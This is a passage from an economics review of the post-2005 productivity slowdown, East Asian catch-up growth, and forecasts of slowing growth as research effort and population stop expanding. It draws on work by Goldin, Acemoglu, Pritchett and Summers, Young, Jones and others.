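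The shift to services could also slow growth in output per hour, but probably not by much over ten years. Suppose productivity grows 3 percent a year in goods and 1 percent in services. If services expand from 70 to 75 percent of the economy, overall growth falls from 1.6 to 1.5 percent. Goldin and colleagues find that changes in the relative size of industries explain very little of the slowdown, except in Germany. Most of the slowdown happened within industries, and manufacturing contributed substantially in all five countries.

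Vollrath's argument therefore explains the slowdown in income per person much better than the slowdown in productivity. It also makes the slowdown less worrying, because longer retirement lowers GDP per person without making people worse off in the way that stalled technology would.

### Fewer new firms and slower diffusion

American firms five years old or younger employ less than a fifth of workers but account for about half of growth, according to research that Goldin and colleagues cite. New businesses have become rarer, and workers change employers less often. Ryan Decker and his co-authors found that changes in productivity now vary more from firm to firm, which should have led improving firms to hire more and the others to cut more jobs. Instead, firms now respond less to such changes.

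Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates built a model to compare four possible causes of the slowdown: taxes that reduce the reward for becoming a market leader, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and the spread of knowledge from leading firms to followers. Slower spread of knowledge explained the data best. They also found that the top 1 percent of innovating firms create and buy a much larger share of patents than they used to, and suggested that leaders may use patents to keep rivals from catching up.

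Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with the rest across 24 OECD countries and found that the productivity gap widened by about 2.3 percentage points a year. By their estimate, this lowered TFP growth by about 0.6 points a year. That is equal to more than a third of the American slowdown, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the estimate covers the whole period from 1997 to 2014 and the gap was already widening before growth slowed.

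Slower population growth could also explain much of the decline in firm entry and exit, even if knowledge spreads as easily as before. When the workforce grows slowly, there are fewer new workers to hire and fewer new customers to serve, so people start fewer businesses. Existing firms then become older and larger on average, and such firms are less likely to close.

### Market power

A firm with few competitors can charge more, produce less and put off investment. Simcha Barkai estimated that pure profits, the income left after paying for labour and a normal return on capital, rose from −5.6 percent of American income in 1984 to 7.9 percent in 2014. Large firms have also gained market share in most industries, but this may be because they are more productive, in which case their growth raises productivity.

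David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi tried to separate these effects by dividing American TFP growth into better technology inside firms and better allocation, which includes the gain when customers move to more productive firms. Goldin and colleagues used these results to compare 1997–2005 with 2006–2014. They found that better allocation added 0.06 to 0.66 percentage points less to annual TFP growth in the later period, depending on how one estimates firms' markups (their prices relative to the cost of producing one more unit). The average difference, 0.38 points, is 23 percent of the slowdown in output per hour.

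This is weaker evidence against large firms than it looks. In Baqaee and Farhi's calculation, TFP rose because productive firms with high markups gained customers. Part of the slowdown could therefore have come from productive firms expanding more slowly, and breaking them up would not necessarily help.

The profit estimates are also uncertain. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that the income left over after measured labour and capital costs was higher in the 1960s and 1970s than it is now. Productivity grew quickly for much of that time, so high profits and fast growth can go together.

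Philippe Aghion and his co-authors offer a more specific explanation, which links market power to the end of the IT revival. Cheap IT first lets the most efficient firms expand into new markets, and productivity rises as they replace weaker ones. Eventually the efficient firms mostly compete with one another, which lowers the profits they expect from further innovation, so they do less research and growth slows.

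### Weak investment after the crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, many firms found it harder to borrow and had fewer customers, so they bought less equipment and had less money for research. Goldin and colleagues attribute 0.35 percentage points of the American slowdown, or 22 percent of it, to the crisis. They attribute 0.70 points to slower growth in capital per hour and, as a rough estimate, assign half of that to the crisis and half to longer-term causes.

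Fernald and colleagues, by contrast, find that capital explains none of the slowdown. Much of the disagreement is over method. Goldin and colleagues use the usual accounting, while Fernald and colleagues, like Jones, count capital only when it changes relative to output. The ratio of capital to output did not fall after 2007. With capital's exponent at one third, the 0.91-point fall in American TFP growth that Goldin and colleagues report would eventually slow growth in output per hour by 1.37 points. That leaves only about a quarter of a point of the slowdown for any independent weakness in investment to explain.

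Earlier crises also give little support to this explanation. Nicholas Oulton and María Sebastiá-Barriel found that financial crises in advanced economies permanently reduced employment but typically not the long-run level of TFP. The IMF has some evidence that the 2008 crisis did more damage, especially in continental Europe, because firms with weak finances cut spending on research and other intangible assets.

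A broader version of the argument is that strong demand contributed to the rapid growth before the slowdown. Equitable Growth points out that 1995–2004 was the only decade of the previous four with sustained strong demand, and also the one when productive capacity grew rapidly. It suggests that demand may deserve 30 to 50 percent of the credit. If so, weaker demand could have slowed productivity growth before the crisis. But American productivity growth rose again after the 2001 recession, when demand was weak, which is hard to reconcile with such a large share.

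### Industries held back by their suppliers

An electric car needs good software, motors and batteries. If batteries improve slowly, better software improves the car much less. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) argue in *Bottlenecks* that rapid progress in electronics, combined with slow progress elsewhere, has created many such bottlenecks.

Suppose an industry depends on two inputs, a and b, and the quality of its product is their harmonic mean, 2ab ÷ (a + b). If both inputs improve from 1 to 2, quality also rises from 1 to 2. If one improves to 3 and the other stays at 1, the inputs still average 2, but quality rises only to 1.5.

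Acemoglu and colleagues tested this idea on 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. An industry's TFP grew faster when its suppliers' average TFP growth was higher, but more slowly when their growth rates varied more. Doubling the variance of those rates was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less TFP growth. Across manufacturing, the variance has roughly tripled since the early 1970s. They estimate that manufacturing TFP would have grown about twice as fast in 1997–2007 if suppliers' growth rates had varied only as much as they did in 1977–1987.

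An industry and its suppliers may be responding to the same events, which would make the relationship misleading. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the part of American suppliers' growth that matched patterns in Britain, France and Germany, and got similar results. The relationship also holds for patents. The researchers still call the size of the effect "suggestive but far from definitive".

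A larger difficulty is that their data end in 2007. They estimate a heavy drag on manufacturing in 1997–2007, which includes most of the IT revival, when productivity across the economy grew unusually fast. Uneven progress may explain why that revival was not larger, but they don't estimate how much it contributed to the slowdown after 2005.

### Dates and countries

Goldin and colleagues propose two useful tests for any explanation of the slowdown. The proposed cause should have changed around 2005, and that change should have occurred in many countries.

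| Explanation | Did the cause change around 2005? | Is it present in many countries? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the IT gains | Yes | Probably |
| Gradual exhaustion of inventions | No, it is a slow trend | Yes |
| Ageing and services | No, these are slow trends | Yes |
| Fewer new firms, slower diffusion | Mostly earlier | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Market power | Partly | Yes, but weaker outside the United States |
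| Weak investment after the crisis | Too late for the United States | Yes |
| Uneven progress among suppliers | Earlier | Yes, in several |

The explanation that the IT gains ended does best on the first test. It used to do worse on the second, because Europe seemed to have missed the revival. Revised data have narrowed the gap. In a 2009 version of the main European database, TFP from 1995 to 2007 grew 0.7 percent a year in Germany and 1.2 percent in the United States. In the 2021 version, the figures are 1.1 and 1.3 percent. Growth in output per hour still slowed in Germany and France during those years because capital and skills contributed less. Fernald and colleagues caution that the versions differ in method, but if the new figures are right, northern Europe had TFP gains that could end when the American ones did.

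The decline in new firms is harder to date. In the United States it goes back to at least the late 1980s and continued through the revival. High-tech firms are an exception, with a boom and bust that closely matched the rise and fall in productivity growth. Across 18 OECD countries, rates of firm entry and job reallocation fell by 3 to 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2015, but in France and Japan the entry rate fell by at most 1 point. Markups have also risen in many countries. Outside the United States, they rose mainly because individual firms charged more, and sales shifted less towards high-markup firms than Baqaee and Farhi found in the United States.

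Slow trends can still be part of the explanation. If ideas were becoming harder to find all along, or if TFP grows by a constant amount each year, the IT revival could have hidden the decline in growth for a decade. The slowdown would then have begun when the revival ended, and the slow trends would explain why growth was so weak afterward.

Goldin and colleagues also attribute 8 percent of the slowdown in the United States to slower growth in trade and 17 percent to slower growth in intangible assets such as software and research. None of the shares is precise. Their estimates for all the causes add up to 105 percent of the slowdown, and the total ranges from 15 percent using the low estimate for each cause to 195 percent using the high one.

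### What would bring growth back

If Gordon is right, productivity growth will stay low until another technology as broad as electricity arrives. ITIF also ties growth to such technologies but is more hopeful. It argues that a new general purpose technology usually brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth once it is cheap and good enough, and that AI could move American productivity growth back towards its pre-2007 average.

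Ageing reduces growth in income per person only while the share of people in work keeps falling. Once that share settles, income per person can again grow as fast as output per hour, although from a lower level.

Slow diffusion should be easier to reverse, because the better methods already exist and other firms only have to adopt them. Stronger competition or weaker patents might help. But catching up is a one-time gain. If firms recovered the missing 15 percent of output over ten years, growth would be about 1.4 percentage points higher for that decade and then fall back, a pattern that would look much like the IT revival in the data.

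Of the proposed causes, weak demand should have been the quickest to reverse, but recoveries in demand have not brought a lasting pickup in TFP growth. By 2019 American unemployment was at its lowest in about fifty years, yet TFP had hardly risen since 2007. Demand recovered quickly after the pandemic, and TFP rose well above its earlier path in 2021, but Fernald and colleagues find that it was roughly back on that path by late 2022.

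Of the explanations for the slowdown, uneven progress among suppliers implies the most dramatic recovery. If lagging industries speed up, Acemoglu and colleagues write, "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity should ensue", though they call this prediction "perhaps even rash" in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. The bottlenecks they list include pharmaceuticals and turbine generators. On their estimates, AI would raise growth most by speeding up such industries. If it mainly improved software and computer chips, it would widen the imbalance and hold other industries back further.

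## What catch-up growth shows about limits at the frontier

Income per person in China grew about 8 percent a year between 1977 and 2010, four times the frontier's rate. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had similar booms earlier. These booms show how fast an economy can build, invest and train people when it doesn't have to wait for new inventions, which helps explain what holds the frontier to 2 percent.

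*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers 2014) uses the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts, to divide each country's record into episodes of roughly steady growth. The paper's growth rates appear below beside Maddison's estimates of starting incomes. The rates for South Korea and China are each averages over two successive episodes.

| Economy | Boom | Growth per person (% a year) | Starting income (about, % of US) | Growth in the next episode (% a year) |
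|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0 | 32 | 3.4 |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 6.9 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8 | 12 | 3.5 |
| China | 1977–2010 | 8.2 | 5 | – |

The dates depend on the method. In Maddison's figures, Japan grew about 8 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, starting from an income a fifth of the American level. Maddison thought official statistics overstated Chinese growth, and his own series puts it closer to 6.5 percent a year. Even so, these rates transformed living standards within a generation. Sarel (1995) calculates in *Growth in East Asia* that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638 percent richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72 percent for the average person outside Asia.

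American income took about 40 years to double at its 1870–1929 rate, while South Korea's doubled about every ten years. Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott found that countries that started later usually took much less time to go from 10 to 20 percent of the American income level of 1985. A late starter has more existing technology to adopt. Parente and Prescott blame late starts on barriers such as rules and monopolies that protect old ways of working.

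### Why a poor country can grow so fast

One reason is that capital earns more where it is scarce. In Solow's model the return on capital is α × Y ÷ K. If α is one third and a country uses frontier technology but has a tenth as much capital per worker, its output per worker is 46 percent of the frontier's and its return on capital is 4.6 times as high. If capital earns 11 percent a year before depreciation at the frontier, it earns about 50 percent in the poorer country, which makes a very high rate of investment worthwhile.

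Scarce capital can't be the whole explanation, though. If lack of capital alone held a country at 10 percent of frontier income, the country would have a thousandth of the frontier's capital per worker, and that capital would earn about 1,100 percent a year. Nobody finds returns like that across a whole economy. Most of the gap must therefore come from technology, skills and organisation, much of which a country can copy. It can buy machines, license designs and hire engineers who have already built similar factories, without paying for the experiments that failed.

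Both effects weaken as the gap closes. A simple formula captures this:

growth = frontier growth + c × ln(frontier income ÷ own income)

Here c is the share of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, that the country closes each year. Suppose c is 3 percent, the frontier grows 2 percent a year, and the country starts at 10 percent of frontier income.

| Years since start | Income (% of frontier) | Growth (% a year) |
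|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 18 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 28 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 39 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 89 | 2.3 |

Average growth over the first 30 years is 6.6 percent, close to South Korea's rate from the same starting point. But instead of fading during the boom, South Korean growth rose from 6.3 to 8.4 percent in 1982. Chinese growth also rose in 1991.

Most poor countries have not followed this path. Pritchett and Summers find that for much of the period since 1980, poorer countries grew slightly more slowly than richer ones with the same past growth. A large gap makes fast growth possible, but a country still needs a government and firms that take advantage of it.

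### More inputs or better technology in East Asia

Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, used censuses, wage surveys and national accounts for four economies to estimate how much of the boom came from copying technology and how much from investment and work. He concluded that their output had grown at an almost unprecedented rate but their TFP had not.

In Singapore, the share of the population with a job rose from 27 to 51 percent between 1966 and 1990, which by itself added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per person. Investment rose from 11 percent of Singapore's GDP in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984, and from about 5 percent of South Korea's in the early 1950s to nearly 40 percent in 1991. The share of South Korean workers with some secondary schooling rose from 27 to 75 percent.

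South Korea's non-farm output grew 10.4 percent a year. Capital grew 13.7 percent a year and received 32 percent of income, so it contributed 4.4 percentage points. Labour, adjusted for hours and skills, grew 6.4 percent a year and received 68 percent of income, so it contributed another 4.4 points. That leaves 1.6 points for total factor productivity (TFP).

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, estimated TFP from prices instead of quantities:

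TFP growth = α × growth of the return on capital + (1 − α) × growth of wages

If an economy gets more from the same inputs, someone must earn more from them. The table shows Young's figures in percent a year for 1966–1990 (to 1991 for Hong Kong) and how Hsieh's estimates compare with those based on quantities.

| Economy | Output per person | Output per worker | TFP (Young) | TFP from prices (Hsieh) |
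|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 | Similar |
| Singapore | 6.6 | 4.0 | −0.3 | More than 2 points higher |
| South Korea | 6.9 | 5.7 | 1.6 | Similar |
| Taiwan | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1 point higher |

The main disagreement is over Singapore. Its capital grew 3 percent a year faster than its output, so the return on capital should have fallen steeply, but Hsieh found that it stayed constant. Because capital receives about half of income, this difference in the return alone raises estimated TFP growth by about 1.6 percentage points.

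Fernald and Neiman (2010), in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, largely resolve the dispute in Young's favour. They argue that market interest rates were a poor guide to what favoured firms in Singapore paid for capital. In 1974, when market rates averaged 10 percent, the government lent to a shipbuilder at 5.5 percent and to Singapore Airlines at 6.5 percent. Taxes on foreign manufacturers fell from about 40 percent of profits to under 10 percent by 1990. In addition, some of the income that looked like a return on capital was monopoly profit. After adjusting for these factors, they find that technology in Singapore got slightly worse, as Young had said.

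Young's results are consistent with a larger role for technology than his title suggests, because the usual accounting, which he used, attributes less growth to technology than Jones's convention does. Under Jones's convention, South Korea's growth of 4.0 percent in output per skill-adjusted hour consists of about 2.4 points from TFP and 1.6 from capital growing faster than output. Japan also had much faster TFP growth than the four economies Young studied. He cites 4.1 percent a year for 1952–1973, when American TFP grew about 1.4 percent.

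### How long fast growth lasts

Pritchett and Summers found 28 episodes since 1950 in which income per person grew more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, only one more than the minimum their method allows. By 2010, 21 of the episodes had ended, and growth slowed after 19 of them. Median growth in the episodes that followed was 2.1 percent. Taiwan's 32 years and China's 33 were the longest runs in the data.

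A country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next. A country growing 6 percentage points faster than average can be expected to grow only about 2 points faster ten years later. Past growth accounts for 6 to 13 percent of the differences in growth between countries in the following decade. *Characterizing growth instability* (Russo, Foster-McGregor and Verspagen, 2019) also finds that developing countries have less stable growth trends than rich ones.

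Pritchett and Summers' forecast for China has held up fairly well. They predicted that output per person would grow 5.0 percent a year in 2013–2023, and by China's official figures it grew between 5.5 and 6 percent. Extending the previous decade's rate would have given 9.7 percent. In 2012 the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre expected output per worker to grow 7.1 percent a year in 2016–2020.

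Pritchett and Summers argue that rich countries' steady growth is less remarkable than it looks. Extending Denmark's 1910 income at the growth rate of the time, 1.9 percent, would have predicted its 2010 income to within about 1 percent. They point out that this works because Denmark was already growing at close to the world average, so regression to the mean would barely change its growth rate.

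The worldwide average growth rate may be about 2 percent because technology spreads from the frontier. If it does, a country that has settled at half or a tenth of frontier income will grow at the frontier's rate from then on. Pritchett and Summers find that lasting features of a country, such as its institutions, seem to affect its level of income more than its growth. This is consistent with institutions determining how far behind the frontier a country settles, and the frontier's growth determining how fast it grows after that. The evidence is only suggestive, because a worldwide average also includes countries that are collapsing or catching up.

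### Japan's slowdown

Japan's income rose from about 32 percent of the American level in 1959 to about 65 percent in 1970, closing nearly 9 percent of the logarithmic gap each year. If Japan had kept closing the gap at that rate while the frontier grew 2 percent a year, its growth would have averaged 3.8 percent over the next two decades. Actual growth after the boom was 3.4 percent. Even if nothing had gone wrong in Japan, catch-up would have led us to expect growth to slow by roughly as much as it did, which was more than 5 percentage points.

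The timing fits less well. The formula implies that growth should have halved during the 1960s, but growth was faster in the second half of the decade than in the first. It then fell abruptly, just before growth slowed across the rich world.

South Korea and Taiwan help separate the two explanations. They went through the same oil shocks but were much further behind, and they kept growing at more than 6 percent. They slowed only in the 1990s, when South Korea had reached about two fifths of American income and Taiwan about half. Other researchers find that TFP in both countries rose in a nearly straight line, which would also make percentage growth fade. By contrast, growth in Greece and Portugal fell from about 7 percent to less than 2 percent in 1973, when both still had less than half of American income.

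In a broader test, Pritchett and Summers estimate that a country with China's 2011 income and average growth had a 4.5 percent chance of a sharp slowdown around any given year. Raising its income to $20,000 increases the chance only to 5.7 percent, while raising its growth to China's rate, with income unchanged, increases it to 14.4 percent. Fast growth is prone to sharp slowdowns at any income, so one country slowing near the frontier is weak evidence that being near the frontier caused the slowdown. Stronger evidence is that no large economy has caught up with the United States and kept growing at several times 2 percent.

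Japan's stagnation after 1991 needs a different explanation. Its income per person was then more than four fifths of the American level. A country that close behind the leader should still grow a little faster than it, but Japan grew more slowly.

### What limits the leader

For 24 years South Korea's capital stock outside farming doubled about every five years, while millions of people moved into new industries and stayed in school longer. A country can evidently put up buildings, install machines and train workers much faster than 2 percent growth requires.

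The United States could not get the same result by investing as South Korea did. Suppose its capital per worker grew 13.7 percent a year with no new technology. After ten years it would have almost four times as much capital but only 58 percent more output, and the return on capital would have fallen from 11 percent to about 4.4 percent. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the last machines added would not earn enough to cover their own depreciation. Schooling and the share of people in work have also already made most of their possible gains. New technology keeps further investment worthwhile at the frontier, so its supply is the more likely limit on growth.

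That argument is stronger for construction and investment than for reorganisation. A South Korean firm building its first factory in 1970 could put a motor on every machine, because American manufacturers had spent decades learning that this was the way to use electricity. American retailers in 1980 had no one to copy when they were working out how to run a business around computers. A follower copies the organisation along with the machine, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a leader can work out what to do with an invention.

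Followers also had richer economies to trade with, while the frontier has to develop its own machinery and markets. South Korea and Taiwan could buy equipment they did not yet know how to make and sell their output in markets much larger than their own. China's size makes it a better guide to what a large economy can do, but it too relied on foreign machinery and customers.

No large economy has come close to growing 30 percent a year. The fastest episode in Pritchett and Summers's list is Trinidad and Tobago's, at 9.8 percent a year, and the fastest in a large economy is Japan's, at 9.0 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China grew about 15 percent in single years, so reaching 30 percent would take only one more doubling. Their definition requires only a single year of such growth, so the comparison is fair, but sustained growth of 30 percent would be three times China's sustained 10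 percent. Parts of an economy have come closer, such as South Korean manufacturing, where output grew about 20 percent a year from 1966 to 1970.

The fast-growing catch-up economies had far more technology available than they could absorb, but something still limited their growth to about 10 percent a year. Their record is therefore the best available estimate of how fast an economy can grow when ideas are plentiful but people still have to do the building, training and managing.

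## Forecasts of slower growth as population and research stop expanding

A long rise in the number of researchers has helped sustain growth at the frontier. That rise may eventually end, because world population growth is slowing and some countries' populations are already shrinking.

### If research effort stops growing

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the values that Jones finds roughly fit American data, the idea equation becomes

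growth of A = δ × S ÷ A³

where A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort and δ is a constant. In percentage terms A³ grows three times as fast as A, so its increase each year is

d(A³)/dt = 3 × A³ × growth of A = 3 × δ × S

If S is constant, A³ rises by the same amount every year. Set A to 1 today and call today's growth rate g, which makes δ × S equal to g. After t years,

A³ = 1 + 3gt

growth of A = g ÷ (1 + 3gt)

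If research stops expanding today, with the stock of ideas growing 1 percent a year, that growth slows to 0.4 percent a year after 50 years and 0.25 percent after a century. If income per person rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, it is 59 percent higher after a century, compared with 170 percent if growth had stayed at 1 percent. Income first doubles after 233 years, and the next doubling takes almost 1,900 years because each doubling needs eight times as much research as the one before.

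The calculation starts with growth of 1 percent a year, about what ideas contributed to American growth in Jones's 2022 accounting, so it assumes that schooling and the other temporary sources have already stopped adding to growth. Starting at 2 percent makes little difference after a century, when growth is still only 0.29 percent, because faster early progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

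### If the population shrinks

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, works out what happens when research effort falls along with population. If a million researchers decline by 1 percent a year, they and all their successors will do only 100 million years of work between them. A finite amount of research can produce only a finite improvement. If research effort falls at rate η,

A³ = 1 + (3g ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

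and A can never exceed (1 + 3g ÷ η)^(1/3). If g and η are both 1 percent, this ceiling is 59 percent above today's level, and income gets halfway there in about 50 years. Jones puts the ceiling at 60 to 90 percent above today's income. The higher figure comes from λ = 0.75 and φ = −1, which fit the evidence about as well. Even in Romer's model, where φ equals 1, income stops at 2.7 times today's level.

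The table starts from idea growth of 1 percent a year, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Each cell gives the growth rate in percent, followed by income relative to today.

| Years from now | Research effort grows 1% a year | Research effort is constant | Research effort falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69 (1.23) | 0.57 (1.21) | 0.47 (1.18) |
| 50 | 0.56 (1.43) | 0.40 (1.36) | 0.28 (1.30) |
| 100 | 0.44 (1.83) | 0.25 (1.59) | 0.13 (1.43) |
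| 200 | 0.37 (2.72) | 0.14 (1.91) | 0.04 (1.53) |
| Eventually | 0.33 (no limit) | 0 (no limit) | 0 (1.59) |

After fifty years, income is only about 10 percent higher if research effort grows than if it shrinks. Growth slows in all three columns because research effort would have to grow 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing 1 percent a year. Most of the slowdown in the next few decades would therefore come from slower growth in research, and a falling population would matter mainly after that.

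Jones calls the outcome in which income per person levels off the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. In the alternative, the "Expanding Cosmos", population and income per person both grow forever. The outcome depends on whether women have more or fewer than about 2.1 children on average, the replacement level at which each generation is as large as the last. A small difference in average family size, such as 1.9 children instead of 2.2, is therefore enough to produce stagnation instead of endless growth.

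With a smaller population, each person would have more land and machines, but population decline alone can't keep raising capital per person. Machines wear out by 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations rarely shrink by more than 1 percent. In the earlier Solow example, changing population growth from plus 1 to minus 1 percent a year would raise income per person once, by about 15 percent.

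### The cost of waiting

In Jones's model, parents value children but ignore the ideas those children may discover, which benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. With parameter values Jones considers realistic, the population falls 0.5 percent a year. On the best path, the population would grow 1.16 percent a year and income would grow 0.43 percent.

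A society can also wait too long to change course. Once the growth of ideas has fallen to about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because knowledge is by then so large relative to the population that the ideas of a few more children add very little. With Jones's numbers and ideas growing 1 percent a year today, that point is about 240 years away.

On the better path, parents would spend 46 percent of their time producing and raising children, compared with an eighth in the model's starting position. This path disappears if, as people get richer, they value extra income a little less than Jones assumes. The Empty Planet result is much more robust because it requires only that the population falls and that ideas come from people.

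### Population and fertility

The UN (2024) expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its forecast for 2100 is 700 million lower than it was a decade earlier. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of the same projections, women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and fewer than 2.1 in more than half of all countries.

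Population will fall sooner in some of the places that do much of the world's research. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* reports that China's population will drop from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, or about 1 percent a year. CNA's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long-term decline* (2026) reports that researchers expect the European Union's population, now 450.6 million, to peak in 2029.

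The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN is too optimistic. Their August 2026 paper, abstracted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), concludes that world fertility is probably already below replacement for the first time in history. They separated the trend common to 236 countries from each country's own trend, and found that 219 of the national trends point downwards and none is levelling off. Their model has population peaking at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻 (Red Star News) in *新研究* (2026).

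The paper forecasts only a small rebound in fertility. Its conclusion, reposted by Sawyer (2026) in *New Paper*, gives rough guesses for where fertility will settle. The table shows what each guess would mean if the whole world had that fertility, a generation lasted 30 years and the share of people doing research stayed constant.

| Children per woman | Where they expect it | Eventual fall in population (% a year) | Ceiling on income (today = 1) |
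|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Very religious societies | 0.5 | 1.90 |
| 1.5 | Northern Europe | 1.1 | 1.54 |
| 1.2 | Latin America | 1.9 | 1.38 |
| 1.0 | East Asia | 2.5 | 1.30 |

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say they don't know whether fertility will recover, since no society has been through this before. Their disagreement with the UN makes only a small difference to growth this century, even though the two projected peaks are thirty years apart. A peak of 9.0 billion instead of 10.3 billion means about 13 percent fewer people, and with a constant share of them in research, income would end up only about 4 percent lower. Whether the population then stabilizes or keeps shrinking matters much more, because only continued shrinking puts a ceiling on income.

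### The number of researchers

In 2021 Jones used the OECD's counts of full-time equivalent researchers to check whether research effort was still growing as fast as before:

| Region | First period (% a year) | 2003–2018 (% a year) | Idea growth the later rate could sustain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 (1981–2003) | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| OECD countries | 4.1 (1981–2003) | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| OECD, China and Russia | 3.2 (1991–2003) | 3.0 | 1.0 |

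The last column divides the later rate by three, as φ = −2 implies. Growth in research has clearly slowed in the United States and the OECD, which includes most of Europe's large economies. China's rapid expansion offsets most of the slowdown in the combined figure. But it is hard to know how much Chinese research has advanced the frontier and how much has helped China catch up, so Jones puts more weight on the American and OECD figures.

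Slower research growth roughly coincided with the fall in productivity growth after 2005, but explains little of it. If growth in research effort dropped from 4.1 to 2.8 percent a year, the growth of ideas would be only about 0.14 percentage points lower after ten years, whereas American productivity growth fell by 1.5 points.

### Statistical and expert forecasts

A different approach is to extrapolate past growth without a theory of its causes. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used data on income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They removed swings shorter than about 15 years and divided each country's income into a trend shared by all countries and that country's distance from the trend. The growth rate of the shared trend can drift over time.

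The statistical model's median forecast for the shared trend is growth of 1.9 percent a year until 2118. For the United States, its 67 percent interval for the next hundred years runs from 0.7 to 2.6 percent a year. Income would double at the low end and rise thirteenfold at the high end. The idea equation with constant research effort gives average growth of 0.46 percent a year over a century if growth starts at 1 percent, and 0.65 percent if it starts at 2 percent. Both rates are just below the interval, so growth that slow is unlikely under the statistical model but far from impossible.

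When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own past alone, their median forecast was that South Korea would be more than six times as rich as the United States in a hundred years. Their joint model uses many countries together and prevents strange results like this by pulling countries gradually towards the shared trend.

The forecast still depends heavily on how much the underlying growth rate can drift, and Müller and colleagues find that 118 years of data provide almost no information about the amount of drift. If they allow more drift, the slow growth of recent decades counts for more, so the median falls and the interval widens. They also tested the model by forecasting as if from 1977. Relative to the shared trend, about half of the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of the model's predicted outcomes. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably accurate.

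Economists surveyed by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus for a study published in 2018 gave a median forecast of 2.1 percent a year for growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. This is close to Müller and colleagues' population-weighted world forecast of 2.0 percent, which has a 67 percent interval of 1.1 to 3.0 percent. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the experts know the same history that the statistical model uses. World averages also include poor countries that can still catch up, so they tend to overstate growth at the frontier.

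The main disagreement with Jones is over how to interpret the past 150 years of growth. A statistical model uses those years as a sample of how growth behaves, whatever produced it, while Jones treats much of that growth as a long transition that has to end. A forecast near 2 percent in effect assumes that something will replace schooling and research as sources of growth, as they once replaced rising investment. The idea equation does not account for a replacement that nobody has thought of yet.

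### What could delay the slowdown

The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or about one person in 800. If their number grew 3 percent a year in a stable population, one person in 40 would be a researcher after a century, and nearly half of all people would be after two centuries. Increasing the share of people who do research could therefore postpone the slowdown for a long time, but not forever.

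China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and many people there who might have become inventors never had the education or the chance. Jones imagines the world's research workforce growing three- to sevenfold as poorer countries develop. This would eventually raise income by 44 to 91 percent, and if half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

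Women are another large source of missing talent. Jean-Félix Brouillette, whose work Jones cites, found that women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. He estimates that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. Other research finds that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, and that girls, as well as children from poor neighbourhoods, get less exposure to inventors even when their maths scores are just as good.

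The effect of any such increase is easiest to see as a delay. Keeping ideas growing 1 percent a year takes 3 percent more research effort each year, so a given increase lasts a fixed number of years:

| Change | Research effort multiplied by | Years of 1 percent idea growth |
|---|---|---|
| Women invent as often as men | 1.8 | 19 |
| Better tools double each researcher's output | 2 | 23 |
| The world's research workforce triples | 3 | 37 |
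| The world's research workforce grows sevenfold | 7 | 65 |

The first row applies the American share of women inventors to research everywhere. The delays add up if the changes happen one after another, so better tools and a sevenfold expansion could together sustain growth for almost ninety years. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, each delay would be a quarter shorter. Research subsidies work the same way, because they raise the share of people doing research, and that share has a limit.

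### What could prevent it

Raising fertility permanently above replacement would let income rise without limit, but it would not bring back 2 percent growth, because in the long run income grows only about a third as fast as population.

Population could also recover without a change in policy. Jones gives the example of ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose such groups are 1 percent of a population and grow 2 percent a year while everyone else declines by 1 percent a year. They would be a majority after about 150 years, provided their descendants kept having large families. Jones also mentions that medicine might eliminate death. But if fertility stayed below replacement, each generation would still be smaller than the last, so the population would approach a maximum and economic growth would fade as it does with constant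 research effort.

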